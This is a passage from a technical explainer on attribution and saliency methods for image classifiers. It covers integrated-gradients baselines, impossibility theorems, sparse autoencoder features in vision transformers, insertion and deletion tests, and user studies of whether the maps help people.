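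To test their patterns on VGG-16, they subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how well a linear formula could predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. On the two-pixel neuron, an estimate in the direction of the weights leaves s/2 + d in both pixels, which has a correlation of 0.45 with the output. The pattern leaves only d, which is uncorrelated with the output.

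In VGG-16's higher layers, the weights did little better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This is good evidence that distractors shape the weights of real neurons, making them a poor guide to what the neurons detect. However, the measure does not penalize an estimate for including too much. A method that returned the whole image would score well because nothing would be left from which to predict the neuron's output. Kindermans and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare single neurons, because each estimate can vary only along fixed directions. But a high score there does not show that a picture combining thousands of neurons contains only signal.

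They also covered image patches in order of each map's ranking and tracked the network's confidence. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, for PatternAttribution with two patterns per neuron. The version with a single pattern per neuron, which is exact for the two-pixel example, did worse than everything except a random ordering.

This test measures what the network uses, so it can't establish that a map shows the signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves that a common form of removal test assigns importance to suppressors. If we set the weight on pixel 2 to zero, the neuron's output becomes s + d, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 1 (assuming d averages zero). A map that correctly left pixel 2 out of the signal would therefore look unfaithful by that test.

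Sixt and colleagues found that PatternNet's maps also converge. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) reports that PatternNet did poorly on a later benchmark of nonlinear tasks with suppressors. The paper proposes an alternative, PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to the model around one image and then computes a pattern from similar images. Suppose three pixels contain s1 + d, s2 − d and d, and the output is s1 × s2. With s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and d = 1, the gradient is (2, 1, −1), while PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (2, 1, 0). The method needs enough similar images to estimate the covariances, and it usually has to score groups of pixels to make this practical.

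*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also applies the distinction between filters and patterns to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a short list of active features. The encoder acts as a filter because it computes how active each feature is. The decoder acts as a pattern because it writes the feature back into the network's activations. The difference matters when someone tries to delete information. Removing the pattern direction from the pixels (5, 2) leaves (0, 2), which no longer depends on the signal, while removing the filter direction leaves (3.5, 3.5), which still does.

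### Choosing a reference input

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, makes its question more explicit by naming a reference input, or baseline. Its scores explain how the output changes between the baseline and the image. If x′ is the baseline, the score for pixel i is

(x_i − x′_i) × the average derivative with respect to pixel i on the straight line from x′ to x

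The scores always add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. The two-pixel neuron has the same derivatives everywhere, so its scores are 1 × (5 − x′1) and −1 × (2 − x′2).

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (5, −2) | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | (1, −1) | 0 |

Each set of scores has the correct total, but the baseline (2, 2) assigns all of it to pixel 1, and the baseline (5, 5) assigns all of it to pixel 2.

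*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline whose output is near zero and describes a black image as a natural choice for object recognition. This neuron's output is zero for every uniform image, so the near-zero recommendation excludes only the last row. The baseline (2, 2) recovers the signal because it is the same scene without the mark. Kindermans and colleagues point out that choosing such a reference input amounts to estimating the distractor. We could choose it here because we know how the pixels were made, which we could not learn from the neuron's weights.

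A better formula would not remove the dependence on the baseline. Once the baseline is fixed, the scores in the table are the only ones for this neuron that meet the three requirements Taimeskhanov and Garreau examined. For nonlinear models, fixing the baseline still leaves some choice of scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. The paper that introduced integrated gradients calls a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". Researchers later found counterexamples to its claims that the method is unique. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of requirements that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients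 meets.

### When the scores cannot answer the question

The two-pixel neuron causes trouble because "responsible" is ambiguous. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that making the question precise does not always help. They ask how a model's output responds when one input changes within a set distance of its current value, for example whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise the output.

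Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the popular Shapley method SHAP have both properties.

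The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the question is about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question inside that range with a different, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Three models with a single pixel show the idea. Let the pixel's value be 2 and the baseline be 0.

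| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of brightening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2x − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| ReLU(x − 1) + 3 × ReLU(1 − x) | 3 | 1 | −2 | Output rises |

With only one pixel, completeness means that its score must equal the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. The top two models get the same score but respond to brightening in opposite ways. The top and bottom models are identical for every value above 1, but their scores have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every combination of local behaviour and score occurs in some model.

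Therefore, no rule based only on the score can guarantee better results than random guessing. Suppose a rule outputs "brightening helps" at least 90% of the time for every model where brightening does help. Then for some models where brightening doesn't help, the rule still outputs "brightening helps" about 90% of the time or more.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the scores are uninformative for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict the effect of changing single inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets.

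These results are good evidence against using a map to predict the effect of changing one pixel. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because viewers usually interpret whole regions and one pixel has little effect on most image classifiers. The theorem also doesn't cover sufficiently small changes, whose effects the gradient predicts correctly, or linear models, which don't satisfy the richness assumption. It therefore doesn't apply to the two-pixel neuron, whose weights we can recover from its scores whenever the pixel and baseline values differ.

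Later papers have tended to build on the theorem or look for a way around it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take it to mean that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score does not establish that an input is important. They therefore keep only the linearity requirement and build scores up from very simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for simple functions, and proposes scoring groups instead. Scored as one group, the two pixels get 3 from any uniform baseline, but the score no longer shows which pixel contains the signal.

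*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and the same for equally good models. Suppose a third pixel also contains only the distractor. The weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) then recover the signal equally well, so a faithful ranking must differ between the two neurons. This is a problem for studying the scene, but not for finding what drives one particular neuron.

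### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. To test whether the output depends on a pixel, we can try random values near the pixel's current one and check whether the output changes. This test never detects an effect that isn't there, and if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, each run lowers the chance of missing a real effect.

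For example, suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in a pixel, and we want to detect an effect of at least 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. By their formula, each run has at least a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five runs have at least a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance. For ten pixels that may act together, they estimate that a 90% chance requires about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the search is impractical for a whole photograph. It is more useful for checking a few regions that a map highlights.

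Researchers who run a direct test still have to choose what to change. For the two-pixel neuron, darkening pixel 2 alone shows that the neuron uses that pixel, while dimming the light shows that the neuron does not detect lighting. The second test requires a way to change the scene or a good model of how lighting affects both pixels, but for most photographs researchers have only the pixels.

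## Where a transformer feature fires and what drives it

A unit in a convolutional network can depend only on pixels in its receptive field, so its position shows roughly where its cause lies. In a vision transformer, the cause may lie elsewhere, because attention mixes information between patches. Near the top of the network, a patch's token, the list of numbers that represents it, can hold information about a distant part of the image.

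Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use attribution to find the patches that drive a unit in a vision transformer. These patches are sometimes not where the unit is most active, and someone who saw only the photograph and the location of the activation would then look in the wrong place. This is the strongest recent evidence that attribution adds information about a unit.

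### Features instead of neurons

The units in this study are features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers turned to these features partly because a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. It rewrites a token's activations h as a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

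z = ReLU(encoder weights × (h − offset))

rebuilt h = decoder weights × z + offset

Training minimizes the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token, which encourages each feature to represent one recognizable thing.

A feature is a single number computed from the image, so we can ask which patches drive it, as we would for any unit. But the original network never computes this number. A map of a feature shows which patches drive a pattern that the autoencoder found in the network's activations, and the network may not use that pattern.

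Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana. It does not respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A feature in another network, DINOv2, also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Stevens and colleagues also test how changing a feature affects the output. Suppressing a "sand" feature, for example, changes how a program labels the sand in a scene without changing how it labels the rest. This experiment shows how a feature affects the output, but it doesn't show what in the image activated the feature.

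In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to understand than this work had assumed. Their evidence comes mostly from language models. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

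Cammarata also retrained a convolutional image network, InceptionV1, with a modified design, and reports that nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. None of this settles whether neurons are as easy to interpret in the transformer that Han and colleagues studied. If they are, researchers could start their maps from neurons again, as Zeiler and Fergus did. They would still need to separate where a neuron fires from what drives it, because attention moves information between tokens whether we describe those tokens by neurons or by features.

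### A feature that fires on the floor

Han and colleagues used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, whose patches are 14 by 14 pixels. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder on 500 million patches from ImageNet photographs. To explain a feature's activation at one token, they sent relevance back from it through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. They mainly used AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation with rules for attention.

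Their main example is a feature they call "Despair". In one picture, it is most active on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlights spilled pills elsewhere. A researcher who labelled the feature from its most active patch would mistake it for a feature that detects floors.

Two patches are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one shows bare floor and the other shows pills, and each token has a number for how pill-like its patch is, 0 for the floor and 10 for the pills. In the next attention layer, the floor's token takes 20% of its new value from itself and 80% from the pills. The pills' token takes 60% from the floor and 40% from itself. Leaving out everything else in the layer, the new values are

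- floor: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8
- pills: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

A feature that computes ReLU(value − 3) has an activation of 5 on the floor patch and 1 on the pills. Blanking the pills lowers both activations to zero. If the attention weights stay the same, blanking the floor changes neither activation, so the feature is most active at a patch whose pixels don't affect it.

However, the network computes its attention weights from the tokens. If blanking the floor made its token attend equally to both patches, the token's new value would be 5 and the feature would fall from 5 to 2. The floor would then have a removal effect, because its content had directed attention to the pills. So the most active patch may be relevant even when the information came from elsewhere.

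Han and colleagues go further and write that the "Despair" feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. An attribution map can't establish this by itself, because it gives each patch one score. Suppose the pills and the face each have strength 1, and one feature computes the smaller of the two strengths while another computes their average. Both features have an activation of 1, and a map could reasonably give half of the credit to the pills and half to the face in each case. Covering the pills would reduce the first feature to 0 but the second only to 0.5. Testing the claim therefore requires covering the pills, the face and both in turn, and Han and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

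It is also unclear why a network would record anything about pills on the floor. Some background tokens in large vision transformers have unusually large activations, and researchers have suggested that the network reuses these tokens to store information about the whole image. "Despair" would fit that suggestion. But *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) found that the features of such tokens in a small DINOv2 network mostly concern texture and background. Removing the five most active of these features lowered the similarity between the network's original and altered representations by only 0.31%.

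The labels in that study are somewhat doubtful because Varma and colleagues had a language model describe the patches where each feature was most active. If a background token stored information about a distant object, the label would still describe the background, which is the mistake Han and colleagues warn about. Removing the features had only a small effect, and this is better evidence that these tokens matter little because it doesn't depend on the labels. But the result comes from one layer of one network and may not apply to CLIP.

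### How common the problem is

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to estimate how often features fire in a different place from their cause. They counted a feature as non-local if its most active patches did not match its attribution map. Non-local features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, near the top of the network, where they made up about 14%.

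The few cases in the early layers all involved the class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information about the whole image. A feature that is active only on this token has no location in the photograph, so a map of where it fires can't show anything about the image. Attribution has a clear advantage for these features if its scores are right.

The 14% figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share could easily lie between 8% and 22%. But they were the first 100 features, and may not be representative. The study used Matryoshka autoencoders, which train the earliest features to give a rough reconstruction without the later ones, so the first 100 may represent broader things than the rest. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that labelling by hand is subjective.

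More seriously, the definition assumes the attribution maps are correct. If AttnLRP wrongly attributed a feature to the main object in a photograph when the feature responded to the background, the feature would count as non-local. The inspection therefore measures how often two kinds of map disagree, and we need separate evidence to decide which is right.

### Insertion and deletion

That evidence comes from an insertion test. The test starts with a blank image and adds patches from the original, beginning with the one that the map scores highest. After each step, the researcher records the activation. The insertion score is the average of these values:

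insertion score = (1/N) × sum over k of the activation with only the top k patches present

A deletion test starts with the complete image and removes patches in the same order:

deletion score = (1/N) × sum over k of the activation with the top k patches removed

A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The two tests extend the grey-square experiment from one region at a time to a full ranking.

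Han and colleagues compared attribution maps with a ranking of patches by how active the feature was in each. Across the layers, the attribution rankings restored the activation much better. AttnLRP did best, ahead of integrated gradients, the plain gradient and a method that estimates Shapley values. For features that fire on the same patches that drive them, attribution improved only modestly on the activity ranking.

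These results are good evidence that where a feature fires can be a poor guide to what drives it. If the floor drove "Despair", adding the floor first should have worked well. The results are weaker evidence that the attribution maps are specific to each feature, because the comparison ranking is easy to beat when a feature fires on the background. A map that always put the main objects first would also add the pills and the face before the floor. Han and colleagues do not include such a map or a random order in their comparison.

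They also don't report a swap test or a randomization test. A swap test would map another feature that is active at the same floor token. If the pills stood out again, the map for "Despair" would show what that token had collected from the image, not what that feature in particular responds to. This is plausible because AttnLRP reduces negative evidence, as the relevance rules that converged do.

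Even a perfect score would leave much of the map untested. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that both scores depend only on the order of the values in a map. For the three-pixel unit, adding the pixels of (2, 1, 1) to a black image in the order 1, 2, 3 gives activations of 2, 2 and 1. The insertion score is 5/3, the highest that any order can reach. Deleting the pixels in the same order gives 0 at every step, which is the lowest possible score. Any map that ranks the pixels in this order therefore gets a perfect result on both scores, whatever its values are.

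The unit's shares under gradient times input, (2, 0, −1), produce this order. The map (3, 2, 1) produces the same order, so both get perfect scores, even though the second map wrongly credits pixel 2 and makes pixel 3 appear to support the activation.

The ranking of patches is also coarser than Zeiler's claim about contrast within a reconstruction. A 14-pixel patch may contain both a pill and the floor around it, but it gets only one score. Finer maps are difficult to make for transformers. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) explain in *DAVE* that cutting the image into patches and routing information through attention leave grid-like patterns in pixel maps, so many methods score only whole patches. In one of their examples, rotating a photograph by 5 degrees and shifting it by at most 20 pixels made AttnLRP highlight different parts of the object. Some change may be correct, since the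 shift moves details from one patch to another, but a viewer would expect the explanation to stay on the same parts of the object.

### What fills the gaps

Early in an insertion test, the network's input is a few small squares on an otherwise blank image, unlike anything it was trained on. A feature may stay inactive because the image is so unusual, even if the patches that normally activate it are present, or it may respond to the edges of the squares. Other ways of filling the missing area avoid some of these problems but can change the result.

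Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, kept the pixels that their method, SEAMS, had selected in ten photographs and replaced the rest. The average probability of the class was 0.68 when the replacement was plain grey and 0.93 when it was a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability was 0.26 with grey and 1.00 with the blurred copy. The selected pixels were the same each time, so whether they seemed to be enough depended on what surrounded them.

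Another common method estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The result looks more natural than grey, but it can restore information the test was supposed to remove. Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels in 100 photographs and filled in the rest this way. The table shows the average probability that a small vision transformer gave to the class.

| Pixels kept | 10% kept | 20% kept |
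|---|---|---|
| Chosen by SEAMS | 58.8% | 81.3% |
| Random, scattered over the image | 51.6% | 66.1% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| A box in the centre | 13.5% | 33.7% |

With 10% of the pixels, the random selection easily beat integrated gradients, although it uses no information about the network or the photograph. Pixels spread evenly over an image are good for reconstructing it. With 20%, integrated gradients did better, so the ranking of the methods depends on how many pixels the researcher keeps.

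AttnLRP's rank depends heavily on the test. On a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, it came third of ten methods when Trędowicz and colleagues kept its top 10% of pixels, but last when they removed its top pixels first and averaged the class probability over the deletions. This may be because its highest-scoring pixels are scattered. If so, the method both tests use to fill in removed pixels would raise AttnLRP's score in the first test by restoring the rest of the image, and worsen it in the second by restoring the top pixels themselves.

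These experiments explain class outputs and rank single pixels, whereas Han and colleagues explain features and rank whole patches, which are harder to restore from their surroundings. So the experiments don't show that AttnLRP's maps of features are bad. But scoring best on one kind of insertion test is not enough to show that AttnLRP is the most faithful method. A deletion test on the same features would be a useful check.

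### Maps built to score well

Several methods from 2026 search directly for maps that do well when parts of the image are missing. SEAMS adjusts a mask for each photograph over hundreds or thousands of steps. At each step, it replaces the pixels outside the mask with a mixture of two copies of the photograph, one blurred and one heavily distorted. It then changes the mask to keep the network's output close to its output for the original photograph, with a penalty for keeping too many pixels.

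Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network to produce the maps. Sorting pixels makes training difficult, because small changes in a pixel's score usually leave the order unchanged but sometimes change it abruptly. They replace the hard ranking with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks, so that training can gradually improve the insertion and deletion scores.

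On ViT-B/16, the learned maps scored better than integrated gradients, with a higher insertion score (0.611 vs. 0.554) and a lower deletion score (0.138 vs. 0.186). Three more steps of training on each test photograph improved the learned maps' scores to 0.649 and 0.121. The extra steps train the map on the same kind of test used to score it, so part of the gain may come from fitting that test more closely.

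Schinagl and colleagues warn that a method that optimizes single pixels could use fine artifacts to exploit weaknesses in the network being explained, so they train on regions of at least 8 by 8 pixels and vary the grid. They also describe insertion and deletion scores as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

The maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which the paper presents as an advantage. But the map-maker, the network that draws the maps, is built on DINOv3, a large vision model that can already distinguish objects from their backgrounds, so the sharp outlines could come from DINOv3 rather than the classifier. A good test would be to train a new map-maker for a classifier known to rely on the background and check whether the maps still outline the object. Randomizing the classifier's weights while keeping the trained map-maker would not test this, because the map-maker would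 return the same map.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, treat insertion and deletion as the practical test of faithfulness. Their method, TRACE, divides an image into 64 regions and searches for the small set that gives the highest output when the rest are hidden. It tests many random sets, keeps the best ones, and draws new sets that resemble them. The networks they explain include a CLIP ViT-L/14, the type that Han and colleagues used.

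Searching for the highest activation can omit pixels that help determine the actual activation. In the three-pixel unit, keeping only pixel 1 and blacking out the others gives an activation of 2, above the original 1, so this search would select pixel 1 and omit pixel 3, which lowers the activation. A search for the smallest set of whole pixels that preserves the activation would select pixels 1 and 3, because (2, 0, 1) gives 1. For this unit, preserving the activation is the better goal for explaining why it is 1. An insertion score has the same bias as the first search, because any order that raises the activation early scores well.

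Preserving the output has its own limitation, which is clearest in photographs with several copies of the same object. A classifier may recognize strawberries from any one in a basket, so SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and drop the others. The dropped strawberries may have contributed just as much to the original output as the ones it kept. Trędowicz and colleagues say that SEAMS masks should not be read as maps of importance.

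Trędowicz and colleagues also ran a randomization test on 100 photographs. Replacing all the learned weights with random ones produced masks that overlapped very little with the originals, so SEAMS does depend on what the network learned. They also compared two trained networks, a small transformer and a small convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and found that their masks overlapped by less than 15%. They conclude that the two networks rely on different visual evidence, but this comparison gives a reason not to read a mask as the evidence that a particular network used.

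Their own transfer experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. With 10% of the pixels kept, the transformer's average class probability was 60.3% using masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 58.8% using masks made for the transformer itself. The transformer could evidently recognize the photographs from different small sets of pixels, so the masks don't show which of those pixels it relied on when given the whole image.

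## What viewers learn from the pictures

If a picture shows what drives a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit's activation will change when a square covers part of a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can do this, in effect by asking them to predict the results of a grey-square experiment like Zeiler and Fergus's.

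### Predicting the effect of a square

Zimmermann and colleagues chose 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1, treating the average of a whole feature map as one unit. For each unit, they took photographs that activated it strongly and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placing it where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The square was 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the image's width. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

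The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed results from 50 in each of five groups. Four groups saw different reference images for the unit, and the fifth saw none. Accuracy was 67% with nine synthetic images and 60% with no references. It was also 66% to 67% in the other three groups, which saw nine strongly activating photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or the photographs with everything except one patch blurred. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

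The references improved accuracy by only a few percentage points over two simple rules that use no information about the unit. Choosing the copy that showed more of the main object was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the synthetic images by optimisation from random noise, not by backward reconstruction, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether deconvnet pictures weight pixels correctly, or how well viewers would do with them.

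The comparison between synthetic images and ordinary photographs also applies to reconstructions. The synthetic images did not help viewers more than photographs did. Zeiler and Fergus printed each reconstruction beside the image patch that produced it, so a reconstruction is useful only if it helps viewers more than the patch does.

The partly blurred photographs are closer to a reconstruction, because they show which part of a photograph matters. The researchers measured which sharp patch kept the activation highest, so the chosen patch was a good coarse indication of what drives the unit. Viewers still did no better with it than with whole photographs. This suggests that even an accurate map may add little, although a fixed square could cut off part of the relevant structure.

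Photographs clearly help people more than synthetic images do in an easier task, where people choose which of two different photographs activates a unit more. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports 82% accuracy with synthetic images and higher accuracy with photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment online with fewer units and found 84% accuracy with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

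Some of the accuracy in this easier task may come from elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer. They also saw weakly activating examples, and could apparently work out from these what the unit does not respond to.

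Better synthetic images may help viewers more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covered-photograph task with 174 people and a newer optimisation method, MACO. The type of synthetic image significantly affected how often people chose correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class. A viewer who recognises the class can guess that covering the object matters, which is not possible for many hidden units.

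### Looking for an unknown cue

Engineers often want to use maps to find faults, such as a network recognising a disease by a mark the hospital put on the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such faults. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

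The researchers checked that each network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if this switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, each cue did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew part of the right explanation in advance.

They then made maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

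| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image in the reliant network, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image in the normal network, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image in the reliant network and in the normal one | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A viewer who suspects the tag can see it in the maps of tagged images, most clearly with guided backpropagation. The blurred background was much harder to find. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and a correct map of the blur was only 0.13 to 0.21.

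The maps also gave false positives, highlighting the tag in the normal network although adding it rarely changed that network's answer. For the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map resembled a map of the tag alone slightly more than the reliant network's did (0.76 vs. 0.71). The similarity measure may exaggerate this problem, because a map of the tag alone is blank nearly everywhere and any mostly blank map will resemble it. But a tag also has sharp edges, which some methods emphasise whatever the network has learned.

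Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Even a perfect map of those images can't highlight the tag, so the viewer would have to notice something else odd about the map. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for the two networks, so there was little to notice.

The other methods' maps differed more between the networks, so these scores alone don't prove that a hidden cue leaves no trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues effectively. But its evidence comes from comparing networks with and without the cue, and an engineer checking one suspect network usually has no copy without the cue to compare it with.

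Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible planted cues.

| Median rating | Normal network, not told | Reliant network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, told |
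|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know about the cue. That seems slightly too strong, because SmoothGrad maps lowered that group's median rating of the network that relied on the cue from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The maps raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the network. Only TCAV led to a rejection, and only in the group that knew about possible cues. TCAV measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user names, so the user must already suspect the right concept.

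### What the viewer already believes

When a map is ambiguous, viewers can fill in the explanation they expected. Most people assume that a network recognises a dog by its face, and the 60% accuracy without references suggests that such assumptions are often useful. But a map that highlights the face can seem to confirm the assumption even if the method would have highlighted the face regardless of how the network recognises dogs.

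Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that a network uses the face. Suppose also that the map highlights the face 90% of the time when the network uses it and, because faces contain many edges, 80% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing the face highlighted raises the odds that the network uses it from 4:1 to 4.5:1 (4 × 0.9/0.8 = 4.5), so the viewer should now be about 82% sure. The map has provided almost no evidence, but a viewer who doesn't know how often it highlights faces the network doesn't use may feel that it has proved the network uses this one.

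Viewers also have to guess what the network is responding to at a highlighted location. If a map highlights a dog's ear, the network may be responding to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur. A viewer who thinks pointed ears are typical of the breed will probably assume it is the shape.

Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a map. In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), participants used maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

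Some recent studies still rely mainly on viewers' opinions of a map. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw the original image and its correct label, then chose the heatmap that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the network's answer. These questions measure whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful. If a network recognised huskies by the snow, a false map that outlined the dog could easily get a better rating than an accurate one that highlighted the snow.

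This mistake may be especially easy to make with medical images. *Feature salience* points out that brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue. A method that favours anything with strong contrast would therefore highlight what a doctor expects to see, whether or not the network used it.

### A fault that maps helped people find

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that attribution maps can correct a viewer's expectation. Its experiments involved 1,150 people. One network had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied 15 photographs in three sessions, with the network's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. After each session, they predicted the network's answers for new photographs without maps.

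After the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. SmoothGrad and a map made by covering parts of the image also helped significantly. People who saw maps of visually striking areas, which did not depend on the network, scored only 61.4%. The benefit therefore came from information about the network, not just from highlighting.

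This is strong evidence because participants had to predict the network's behaviour instead of rating the maps. The network was also wrong on half of the photographs, so knowing what a husky looks like was not enough to predict its answers.

This task suited maps better than the search for a hospital tag did. Every photograph has a background, so each map could have revealed the fault. Snow and grass are also large and easy to name, and a coarse Grad-CAM map is enough to show them. Participants didn't need to know which pixels mattered most within the highlighted region.

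In another experiment by the same team, maps helped people learn how a network distinguished two families of leaves. But no method helped them predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers attribute this to maps showing where to look but not what to look for, a limitation that matters more when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Scores from a deletion test did not predict which methods would help, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best.

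Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) report similarly mixed results in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Relevance propagation maps helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

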